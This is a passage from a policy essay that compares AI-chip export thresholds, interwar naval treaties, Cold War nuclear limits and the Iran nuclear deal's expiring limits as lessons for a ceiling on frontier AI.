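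The act also made it harder to replace a failing measure, because Congress had written composite theoretical performance, measured in MTOPS, into the law. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute. By then, neither industry nor the government considered MTOPS a valid measure, but officials used it for another four years.

Other countries did not always follow the American increases. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (33 at the time) that coordinate export controls by consensus, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS when the United States raised its own to 190,000. American companies could therefore sell some computers without a licence when competitors elsewhere still needed one. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make future agreements harder.

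### AI chips and design to the threshold

In October 2022, the Biden administration applied performance limits to the chips that train and run AI models. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials included this interconnect limit because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results.

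TPP counts the operations on short numbers that the government stopped counting in 2006. AI models need relatively little numerical precision, so their developers mostly use 16-bit or shorter numbers. APP, which was designed for an older set of dangers, would be zero for a chip that did only 16-bit arithmetic, however fast the chip trained AI models.

Nvidia responded by designing chips to fall just below the legal limit while keeping as much useful performance as possible. The A800 was an A100 with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The later H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it was legal because its connections were slower. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and designed its software to work around the slow connections.

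The government removed the interconnect limit in October 2023, so that a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a limit on performance density:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if their density was 5.92 or more. Without this density limit, a company could have sold many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, for a customer to combine. A company could still get below the limit by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but that makes the chip more expensive. A lower band covered weaker data centre chips, which companies could sell to China after notifying the government.

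Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside that lower band. Its TPP was 2,368, below the limit of 2,400, and its density was about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. It had only about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster, and the 2023 rules did not limit memory speed. Memory speed matters greatly when a model generates text because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters.

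The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world and, for the first time, to the parameters of advanced AI models. The rule came close to being a rising ceiling. Some of its quotas for computing power abroad would have grown on a set schedule through 2027, and its limit on models would have risen automatically if developers released more powerful open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026.

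### Sales to China in 2025 and 2026

The practical limit then moved in both directions. The government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Companies still needed a licence, but the bureau would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The new policy applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, one of the rule's examples, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000. As with the Itanium servers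 in 2002, officials appear to have chosen the limits to fit particular products.

| Chip | TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Considered case by case since January 2026 |
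| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Bureau presumes refusal |

The January rule also limits quantity. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of the total its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Because this limit is indexed to American shipments, it would stop rising once American customers moved on to newer chips. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so later products do not qualify automatically.

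Few H200s reached China at first. In January, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China was rejecting them, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. In July, the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By November, the Commerce Department had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to export, according to records released by a congressional committee. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which reported these figures, noted that it was unclear how many of the approved chips had arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports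 to China* reported that Kessler had pressured staff to approve sales faster.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. The rule counts linked data centres together, whereas the 2006 guide counted only a single server in an ordinary cluster. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a high risk that buyers would divert them, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions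 on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Congress may soon take part of the decision away from the bureau. Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) that support for tighter limits grew in November after allegations about Nvidia's links to a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) explained in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The defence bill has not yet passed.

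### A fixed gap or a fixed limit

These reversals reflect an old disagreement about what the limit should do. A sliding limit rises with American technology and keeps rivals a set distance behind, while an absolute limit stays fixed and lets the gap grow. In September 2022, shortly before the first AI chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the established practice of staying a couple of generations ahead. He wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

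If the best chips double in performance every two years, a sliding limit with a four-year lag would always leave rivals with chips a quarter as fast as the best. An absolute limit set at the same starting level would, after six years, leave them with chips one thirty-second as fast as the best, if they could not get better ones elsewhere.

Supporters of a sliding limit doubt that last condition. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that restrictions could give the Chinese company Huawei a protected market for developing its own chips, and that licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Restricting the equipment is essential to an absolute limit because it slows the rise of the floor. The United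 States had much less chance of slowing that rise in the 1990s, when companies around the world could build clusters from ordinary processors.

Huang's argument also depends on China's response. If the Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips whatever the United States allows, licensed sales will add to their computing power without keeping them dependent on American chips for long. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Few H200s had reached China by July, but companies sought permission to send millions of chips.

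A sliding limit suits a government that mainly wants to stay ahead and accepts its rivals improving at the same rate. It is less suited to preventing a specific danger. A 10,000-MTOPS computer did not become less useful for designing nuclear weapons when faster ones appeared. With AI, older chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a rival with the same methods and a quarter of the computing power would reach a given capability only about 9 to 15 months later. That delay might matter in a race, but it would be short compared with the time many safety researchers want.

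### From computers to AI models

Export controls limit which computers other countries may buy, while American companies continue to build faster ones. Regulators could therefore raise the limits as the market advanced, since the limits did little to slow it. A ceiling on frontier AI would bind the developers themselves, so it could not simply rise with the best model. If every developer obeyed the ceiling, no model would pass it. Foreign models would still matter to a national ceiling, because if anyone can download one, forbidding American companies to build an equally capable model does not keep that capability from people who would misuse it. The case for raising the ceiling would then resemble the State Department's in 2002, and a regulator would need independent tests of foreign models to judge it.

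Chips are easier to regulate than models in one respect, because their specifications change little after sale. Manufacturers could still speed up some computers later for a fee, and under the 2006 guide exporters rated these computers as shipped and again after any upgrade. A model can gain capability much more easily after release, so a ceiling would have to specify which changes require a new test.

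AI developers would probably design their models to fit the threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips. Nvidia reduced only the performance that the rules measured, and the government took a year to close the gap in the 2022 rule. AI developers could respond to a limit on pretraining loss by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, and they release new models more often than Nvidia releases new chips. A law that let the regulator change the measure quickly would avoid the problem that Congress created by writing CTP into a statute, but it would also give the companies under the ceiling more opportunities to lobby for a measure that suited them.

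The upper bound is harder to apply to AI. To set one, a regulator must know which dangerous uses become possible between the old limit and the new one. Defense officials told GAO that a complete list of security-related computer applications would be of questionable value and might be impossible to construct. AI developers can at least test a finished model for known dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, before releasing it, but those tests can miss capabilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects the next improvements in pretraining to bring such capabilities.

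## What did numerical ceilings in naval and nuclear arms treaties achieve?

Unlike export controls, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear treaties that began in the 1970s limited what the parties themselves could build or test. The parties mostly stayed within the limits and put much of their effort into weapons that the limits didn't cover. Most of these limits were fixed or fell over time. Only the naval treaties had a rule for raising them, the escalator clause, which governments used in 1936 and 1938.

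### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each planning large numbers of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty they signed in Washington in February 1922 with France and Italy capped each navy's total tonnage. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The official text published by the FCDO (1924), Britain's foreign ministry, gives the totals. Dividing them by 35,000 shows how many ships of the maximum size each navy could have:

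| Navy | Capital ships, total tons | Ships of maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 |

*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes how the parties also scrapped ships they were already building and took a "holiday" from starting new ones. Governments told one another the size of their new ships, but no inspectors measured them.

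The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships. Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. The argument grew so heated that the negotiators dropped the idea of limiting the total, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). Instead, they limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies then built cruisers up to those limits, so that "the ceiling had become the floor" (StMU Research Scholars, a student history site). The American Pensacola class, for example, came in just under 10,000 tons with ten 8-inch guns. The historian Sadao Asada, quoted by Costlow, found that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design in these years and meant the ships as substitutes for battleships.

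The London treaty of 1930 closed part of the gap. It allowed 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, and it extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. Britain and the United States could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. Competition then moved to light cruisers, which the treaty defined by their smaller guns. Japan built its Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaty lapsed.

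### The escalator clause

France and Italy did not accept the 1930 limits on smaller ships, and Germany was not a party to the treaty. Britain could therefore have been held to its limits while its neighbours built more ships. The escalator clause addressed this by allowing a party to exceed its own limit, after notifying the others, if construction by a country outside these limits materially affected its security. The other parties could then add tonnage in proportion.

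Time reported that Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 because Germany was building a navy. Japan replied that Britain's decision entitled Japan to 28,000 extra tons, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. Japan said it would keep 15,598 tons of submarines and 11,059 tons of destroyers above its limits. The United States also followed Britain. The clause raised every party's limit, so Japan's rose even though German warships in the North Sea hardly threatened it.

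By then Japan had walked out of the negotiations for a new treaty. Britain, the United States and France signed one without it in March 1936. The treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept those on individual ships. It also lowered the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, provided that the other Washington powers agreed to the same figure. Japan didn't agree, so the limit returned to 16 without further negotiation.

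The tonnage limit took longer to change. In early 1938, Britain, France and the United States heard reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to confirm or deny them. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He still wanted to invoke the new treaty's escalator clause, because Japan's secrecy itself affected American security, and he wanted no upper limit.

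Britain wanted a lower limit, but after three months of talks the three governments settled on 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938. Hansard (1938) records the First Lord of the Admiralty telling Parliament that this was the lowest figure on which they could agree. He added that Britain would keep its own ships to 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol, also on 30 June, and Italy joined in December.

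The reports were right. Japan had laid down the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. The new limit of 45,000 tons was still far below the displacement of the ship that had prompted it. The United States designed its Iowa class to the new limit. War broke out in Europe 14 months after the protocol, so nobody knows how long the parties would have kept to it.

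The clause preserved a common limit among the remaining navies, even though the United States had been ready to do without one. But the parties invoked it on suspicion, since they could not see into Japanese shipyards. If a national AI ceiling rose whenever a foreign developer exceeded it, governments would face the same difficulty with models that foreign companies kept private.

### Did the naval limits slow anyone down?

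Costlow thinks arms control mostly confirms what governments have already decided. In 1919, Britain told its armed forces to assume in their budgets that there would be no great war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had been planning a fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers that Japan could not afford, and he privately welcomed a reason to scrap the plan.

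*The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, is more favourable, arguing that the agreement cut short a three-sided race already under way. The U.S. Naval Institute (1991) published a similar argument at the end of the Cold War, presenting the treaties as an example of how arms control at sea can benefit all sides.

Some of Costlow's own evidence supports this second view. Katō told colleagues that the ratio would help Japan by limiting two countries with far more industrial strength. He must have expected the treaty to restrain American building, or Japan would have gained nothing from it. Costlow also argues that the treaty left Britain and the United States too weak to deter Japan in 1941, partly because their politicians kept expecting further agreements and so did not build even as much as the treaty allowed. A treaty that only recorded existing plans could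 hardly have done that much harm. Budgets probably explain why the parties agreed in 1922, but the treaty helps explain why American and British building stayed low for so long afterwards.

The naval limits did not improve relations between Japan and the United States. Asada found that Japan began to treat war with the United States as inevitable in its defence policy just as the treaty made both fleets too small to attack each other. Many Japanese officers regarded the unequal ratio as a humiliation, and their anger was one reason Japan left the treaty.

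### Missiles with more warheads

In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors for defence against missiles, and later to 100. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), it allowed the United States 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet Union 1,607 and 740. Either side could add submarine launchers if it retired older launchers, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

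Each country checked the other mainly by satellite. Satellites could count missile silos, but could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. American engineers had been testing MIRVs since 1968. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) system lets one missile release several warheads at different targets. Since

total warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

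a freeze on launchers alone left the total free to grow. In June 1972, a White House official, Alexander Haig, calculated that America's 1,710 permitted missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, or three and a half each, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. A cap on training compute has the same weakness, with algorithmic efficiency in place of warheads per launcher.

Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger knew about the gap. Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, had argued for a ban on MIRVs in 1969, warning that otherwise "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon and Kissinger left MIRVs out because they expected to stay ahead. Kissinger told senators that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. That advantage did not last, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and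 added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Many of these missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more.

Kieninger concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race. It is hard to be sure, because MIRVs were already being tested before the talks opened in November 1969. The ABM Treaty removed one reason for MIRVs, overwhelming Soviet defences, but both countries kept deploying them. The launcher freeze changed little for the United States, which had already stopped adding missiles in the late 1960s. It may have restrained the Soviet Union more. A White House official worried that Americans would object to the Soviet Union's higher limits, and thought few would accept the explanation that the Soviets had an active building programme and the United States did not. That explanation implies that the Soviet Union could have gone on building without the freeze.

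SALT II, signed in 1979, counted MIRVs too. According to EBSCO, it allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. At most 1,320 of these could carry multiple warheads or, for bombers, long-range cruise missiles, and at most 820 could be land-based missiles with MIRVs. Satellites still could not see inside a missile, so the negotiators agreed that once anyone had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them, even if it carried only one warhead. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries largely observed its limits until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

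### The 150-kiloton test limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that he and the other negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a sliding quota, with perhaps one or two tests a year above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The negotiators dropped the quota, partly because it would have needed far stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

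Accounts differ on how Nixon and Brezhnev arrived at 150 kilotons. An American official told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted 600, that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on 200, and that Nixon then talked Brezhnev down to 150. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe the American figure rising instead, from an arms control official's 75 to Nixon's 100, and then to 150 because the Defense Secretary insisted on at least that. In both accounts, the number came from bargaining rather than from an analysis of which tests were dangerous.

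The limit did little to constrain the two countries. Between 1969 and 1973, the United States carried out seven tests above 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union 18, but by then both had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads. They also delayed the limit until the spring of 1976. The United States used the delay to test designs at roughly two to seven times the limit, and got the data it needed for its next generation of warheads. A ceiling on AI that took effect two years after its announcement would give developers a similar reason to hurry.

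The limit had an obvious loophole because the Soviet Union was also using nuclear explosions for engineering work, such as creating gas storage and digging canals, and nobody could tell such an explosion from a weapons test. A companion treaty closed it in 1976 by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. Negotiating that treaty took a year and a half, compared with three weeks for the main treaty, and the Soviet Union had to accept foreign observers at its largest group explosions.

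### Sixteen years of argument about a number

Neither country ratified the test treaty for years, although both announced in 1976 that they would observe it. Much of the public argument was about measurement. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of the waves it sends through the ground:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

A and B come from explosions of known yield. The bias correction accounts for the rock under the test site, since the hot rock under Nevada absorbs much more of the signal than the rock under the Soviet sites. The effect could be large. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

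In 1977, the US Air Force's scientific advisers agreed that estimates of Soviet test yields needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. They preferred overestimating Soviet yields to missing a violation. As a result, legal tests near the 150-kiloton limit looked illegal, and the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1981 until 1990. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but by no more than the expected random error.

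Officials also described that error misleadingly. American estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore actually have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and that a country planning one could not count on such an underestimate. Even a 200-kiloton test would pass only about one time in five, and if the errors are independent, five such tests in a row would have less than one chance in 2,000 of all passing. A limit can therefore deter repeated cheating even when individual measurements are imprecise.

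Better measurement was also available. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, combining them reduces the factor to

K^(1/√Z)

so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields on site with CORRTEX, a cable buried beside the explosion that the shock wave crushes. It claimed a factor of 1.3, which seismologists could match with stations inside the Soviet Union and a few explosions of known yield. In a joint experiment in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists put it at 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield.

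Van der Vink and Paine think the measurement dispute was mostly a cover for a disagreement about whether to go on testing. President Carter had withdrawn the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban, and Reagan's officials delayed ratification because it might lead to one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries agreed on new verification rules in June 1990 and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. That was seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

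The treaty probably prevented some very large explosions, including ones that might have leaked radioactive material across borders, but it had little effect on the overall pace of testing. While the limit awaited ratification, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. Meanwhile, better missile accuracy had made high yields less important, and weapons designers had learned to predict the yield of a large warhead from a smaller test.

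### START I and New START

The START treaties limited warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them. START I, signed in 1991, entered into force in December 1994 and set falling limits with deadlines three, five and seven years later. New START, signed in 2010, went much lower:

| Treaty | Deadline | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads under the treaty's counting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
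| START I | December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| START I | December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| START I | December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| New START | February 2018 | 700 | 1,550 |

The parties met the final limits of both treaties by the deadline. This is the best evidence in arms control that rival powers can keep to a schedule for years after agreeing to it, although these limits fell after the Cold War, when both sides wanted fewer weapons.

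The warhead figures depend on the counting rules. START I assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, regardless of how many a given missile carried. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry many bombs. New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, but still counted every bomber as one warhead. The two sides exchanged data, notified each other when they moved weapons, and sent inspectors to each other's bases, up to 18 times a year under New START. An inspector could choose a missile and check that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared.

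Costlow argues that New START, as arms ceilings usually do, shifted effort to weapons it did not limit. Russia may have put more effort into intermediate-range missiles, which a different treaty banned, and shorter-range nuclear weapons. It might have built those weapons anyway, since it had its own reasons to want them near its borders.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the limits. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties had already used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. This left the United States and Russia with no limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for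 six months.

Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. The United States instead wanted a better agreement that included China, and no talks were under way when those six months ended, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In July, a Russian diplomat said the Americans had confirmed they were ready to put stored warheads back on missiles, according to Mamrov's report for Russian state television, *Гатилов* (2026). This is one side's claim, but the United States could take that step, because both countries had met the treaty's limits partly by removing warheads from missiles that still had room for them.

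On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they agreed no limits and no timetable (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026), so China has little reason to accept a limit now. If the American and Russian arsenals grow quickly over the next few years, that would suggest New START had been holding them back, but the treaty expired only ten months ago, so it is too early to tell.

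### What the longer-lasting limits had in common

The test limit outlasted the others. In 2007, more than 30 years after it was signed, Timerbaev described it as still legally in force. The treaty renews automatically every five years unless a party gives notice. The Washington treaty also continued by default, until Japan gave notice in 1934. New START ended on a fixed date because nobody had negotiated a replacement. Limits seem to last longer when the parties must act to end them rather than to keep them.

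It probably mattered more that the parties gave up little by accepting the limits. The battleship limits suited governments that wanted to save money, and the test limit suited weapons laboratories that had finished their largest designs. The naval system began to fail as soon as Japan wanted a bigger fleet than the ratio allowed. An AI ceiling that stopped companies from building what they most wanted to build would face similar strain from the start.

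The limits also lasted longer when no country outside the treaty could overtake the parties. For most of the Cold War, no third country's arsenal came close to the American or Soviet one. Germany's naval building led Britain to raise its limits in 1936, and the United States let New START expire partly because it was concerned about China.

Treaties with better inspections did not clearly last longer. New START had the most thorough inspections and lapsed after 15 years, about as long as the Washington treaty lasted without any. The parties observed the nuclear test limit for 14 years while arguing about how to measure it. Inspections may still have prevented cheating or made deeper cuts acceptable.

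These findings rest on eight agreements in four groups. The United States was a party to all eight and the Soviet Union or Russia to five, so they are hardly independent cases. The agreements' features also overlap, since the limit that was easiest to keep was also the one that renewed automatically. None of the eight had a limit that rose on scheduled dates. The evidence on raising limits comes from two uses of the escalator clause and one change in gun size, all within the three years before the Second World War.

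## What happened to the Iran nuclear deal, whose limits were set to loosen by date?

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came closer to a calendar rule than any of the naval or nuclear treaties. Iran accepted limits on its production of enriched uranium, and most of these limits would loosen or lapse on set dates. In return, the other parties lifted many of their economic sanctions. The first of the main nuclear limits was due to loosen in January 2024, but by then the United States had left the agreement and Iran had been exceeding its limits for years.

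Iran made the agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Enrichment raises the proportion of the type of uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit* (Kerr and Katzman, 2018) explains that power stations typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons use about 90%. The same machines, called centrifuges, can produce both, so a civilian enrichment programme also brings a country closer to a weapon.

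### The limits and their dates

Most of the periods ran from 16 January 2016, when the agreement took full effect. The main limits come from its *Annex I*:

| Limit | Initial level | When it was due to loosen or lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, the main plant | 5,060 of the oldest model | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg | January 2031 |
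| Enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | None | January 2031 |
| Testing of the two most advanced centrifuge models | Single machines and small groups | Up to 30 of each model from July 2024 |
| Production of those two models | Only for permitted testing | Up to 200 of each a year from January 2024, without the spinning rotors; complete machines from January 2026 |

Only the work on advanced centrifuges was to expand in stages. The 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment was to stay in place for 15 years and then end. After the tenth year, Iran's enrichment capacity was to follow a long-term plan that Iran gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. The plan was not public, so outsiders could not work out how quickly capacity would grow.

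Monitoring was to outlast the limits. Inspectors could monitor centrifuge part production until 2036 and uranium ore concentrate production until 2041. The ban on certain work towards designing a weapon had no end date.

The agreement set both a date and a milestone for ending some of the remaining sanctions. The United States and the EU were to take further steps to end them in October 2023, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The IAEA's findings could therefore bring the date forward but not postpone it.

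### Working back from one year

The negotiators chose the limits to achieve a particular breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon if it abandoned the agreement. In April 2015, the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, rising to at least a year for at least ten years under the deal.

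The calculation divides the work left to do by the speed of the plant:

breakout time = (work needed for one weapon − work already done on the stockpile) / work the plant does per month

As an invented example, suppose a weapon takes 70 units of enrichment work, the stockpile already contains 30, and the plant does 20 a month. Breakout requires the remaining 40 units, which take two months. Removing three quarters of the centrifuges extends breakout to eight months, and also cutting the stockpile to 10 units extends it to twelve. But if the country then replaces its centrifuges with ones four times as productive, breakout falls to three months. The agreement therefore had to limit the number of centrifuges, their productivity, and the size of the stockpile.

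The one-year breakout time was a political choice. The Washington Institute, a think tank, explains that the United States considered a year long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response. Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, had suggested six to twelve months, according to Brookings' *A former U.S. negotiator maps the Iran end game*. Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* objected that the reason for choosing one year was unclear, and that other countries might ask to enrich uranium on the same terms.

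The breakout calculation was also incomplete. Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that it covers only the time needed to make the material for a bomb, and that building a usable weapon would take several more months or longer. A country would be unlikely to risk so much for a single untested bomb. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant than one inspectors were watching, and the main protection against that was the inspections rather than the breakout calculation.

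### The dispute over the expiry dates

In an interview that April, President Obama said the agreement would secure a breakout time of at least a year for well over a decade, but acknowledged that by years 13 to 15, advanced centrifuges might have cut the breakout time "almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015). Republicans including House Speaker John Boehner cited the remark as proof of the plan's weakness (BTPM, 2015).

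Critics objected that Iran could reach that position legally by waiting 15 years and then building a much larger enrichment plant. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Timeline* projected that breakout time would fall to three weeks within 16 years. *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a Harvard guide (Samore, 2015), gives differing expert estimates for year 15, some of a few months and others of a few weeks. Its experts thought other countries would be reluctant to support new sanctions against Iran if it had complied for 15 years.

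Obama replied that a future president would have the same options he had, including military ones, and would know much more about Iran's programme. Defenders also compared the agreement with having no deal. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* contrasted the one-year breakout time the deal promised with the existing two to three months.

Defenders also argued that Iran would not accept a permanent limit on enrichment. The agreement's preface supports them, as it records Iran's expectation that the initial limits would give way to a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace", towards a commercial programme. The parties also agreed that Iran would eventually be treated under the Non-Proliferation Treaty like any other country without nuclear weapons. Iran did accept permanent restrictions that did not interfere with this aim, such as the ban on weapons design work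 and a promise to send one reactor's spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor lasted.

Some opponents wanted the limits to end only after verified changes in Iran's behaviour. Such a milestone rule would have dealt with the objection that Iran only had to wait, but it could have become the permanent limit that Iran refused. Other opponents thought more sanctions would force Iran to concede more. Samore reports that supporters answered that the coalition imposing the sanctions would collapse if the United States rejected a deal its partners wanted. The United States tried heavier sanctions after 2018, without its partners' support, and has not obtained a stricter agreement in the eight years since.

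### Compliance, withdrawal and breaches

Iran carried out the initial cuts. Before the sanctions ended in January 2016, the IAEA certified that Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The IAEA continued to verify Iran's compliance after that. Kerr and Katzman report that Iran slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, twice in 2016, but that officials in both the Obama and Trump administrations certified that it was keeping its commitments.

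President Trump nevertheless refused to renew the certification in October 2017. He said the agreement's flaws included its expiry dates and its failure to stop Iran developing long-range missiles. His officials also complained that the lifting of sanctions gave Iran money for hostile activities in the Middle East. On 8 May 2018, Trump announced that the United States was leaving and would reimpose its sanctions. The other powers opposed the decision, and Iran promised to keep to the agreement as long as it still received the economic benefits.

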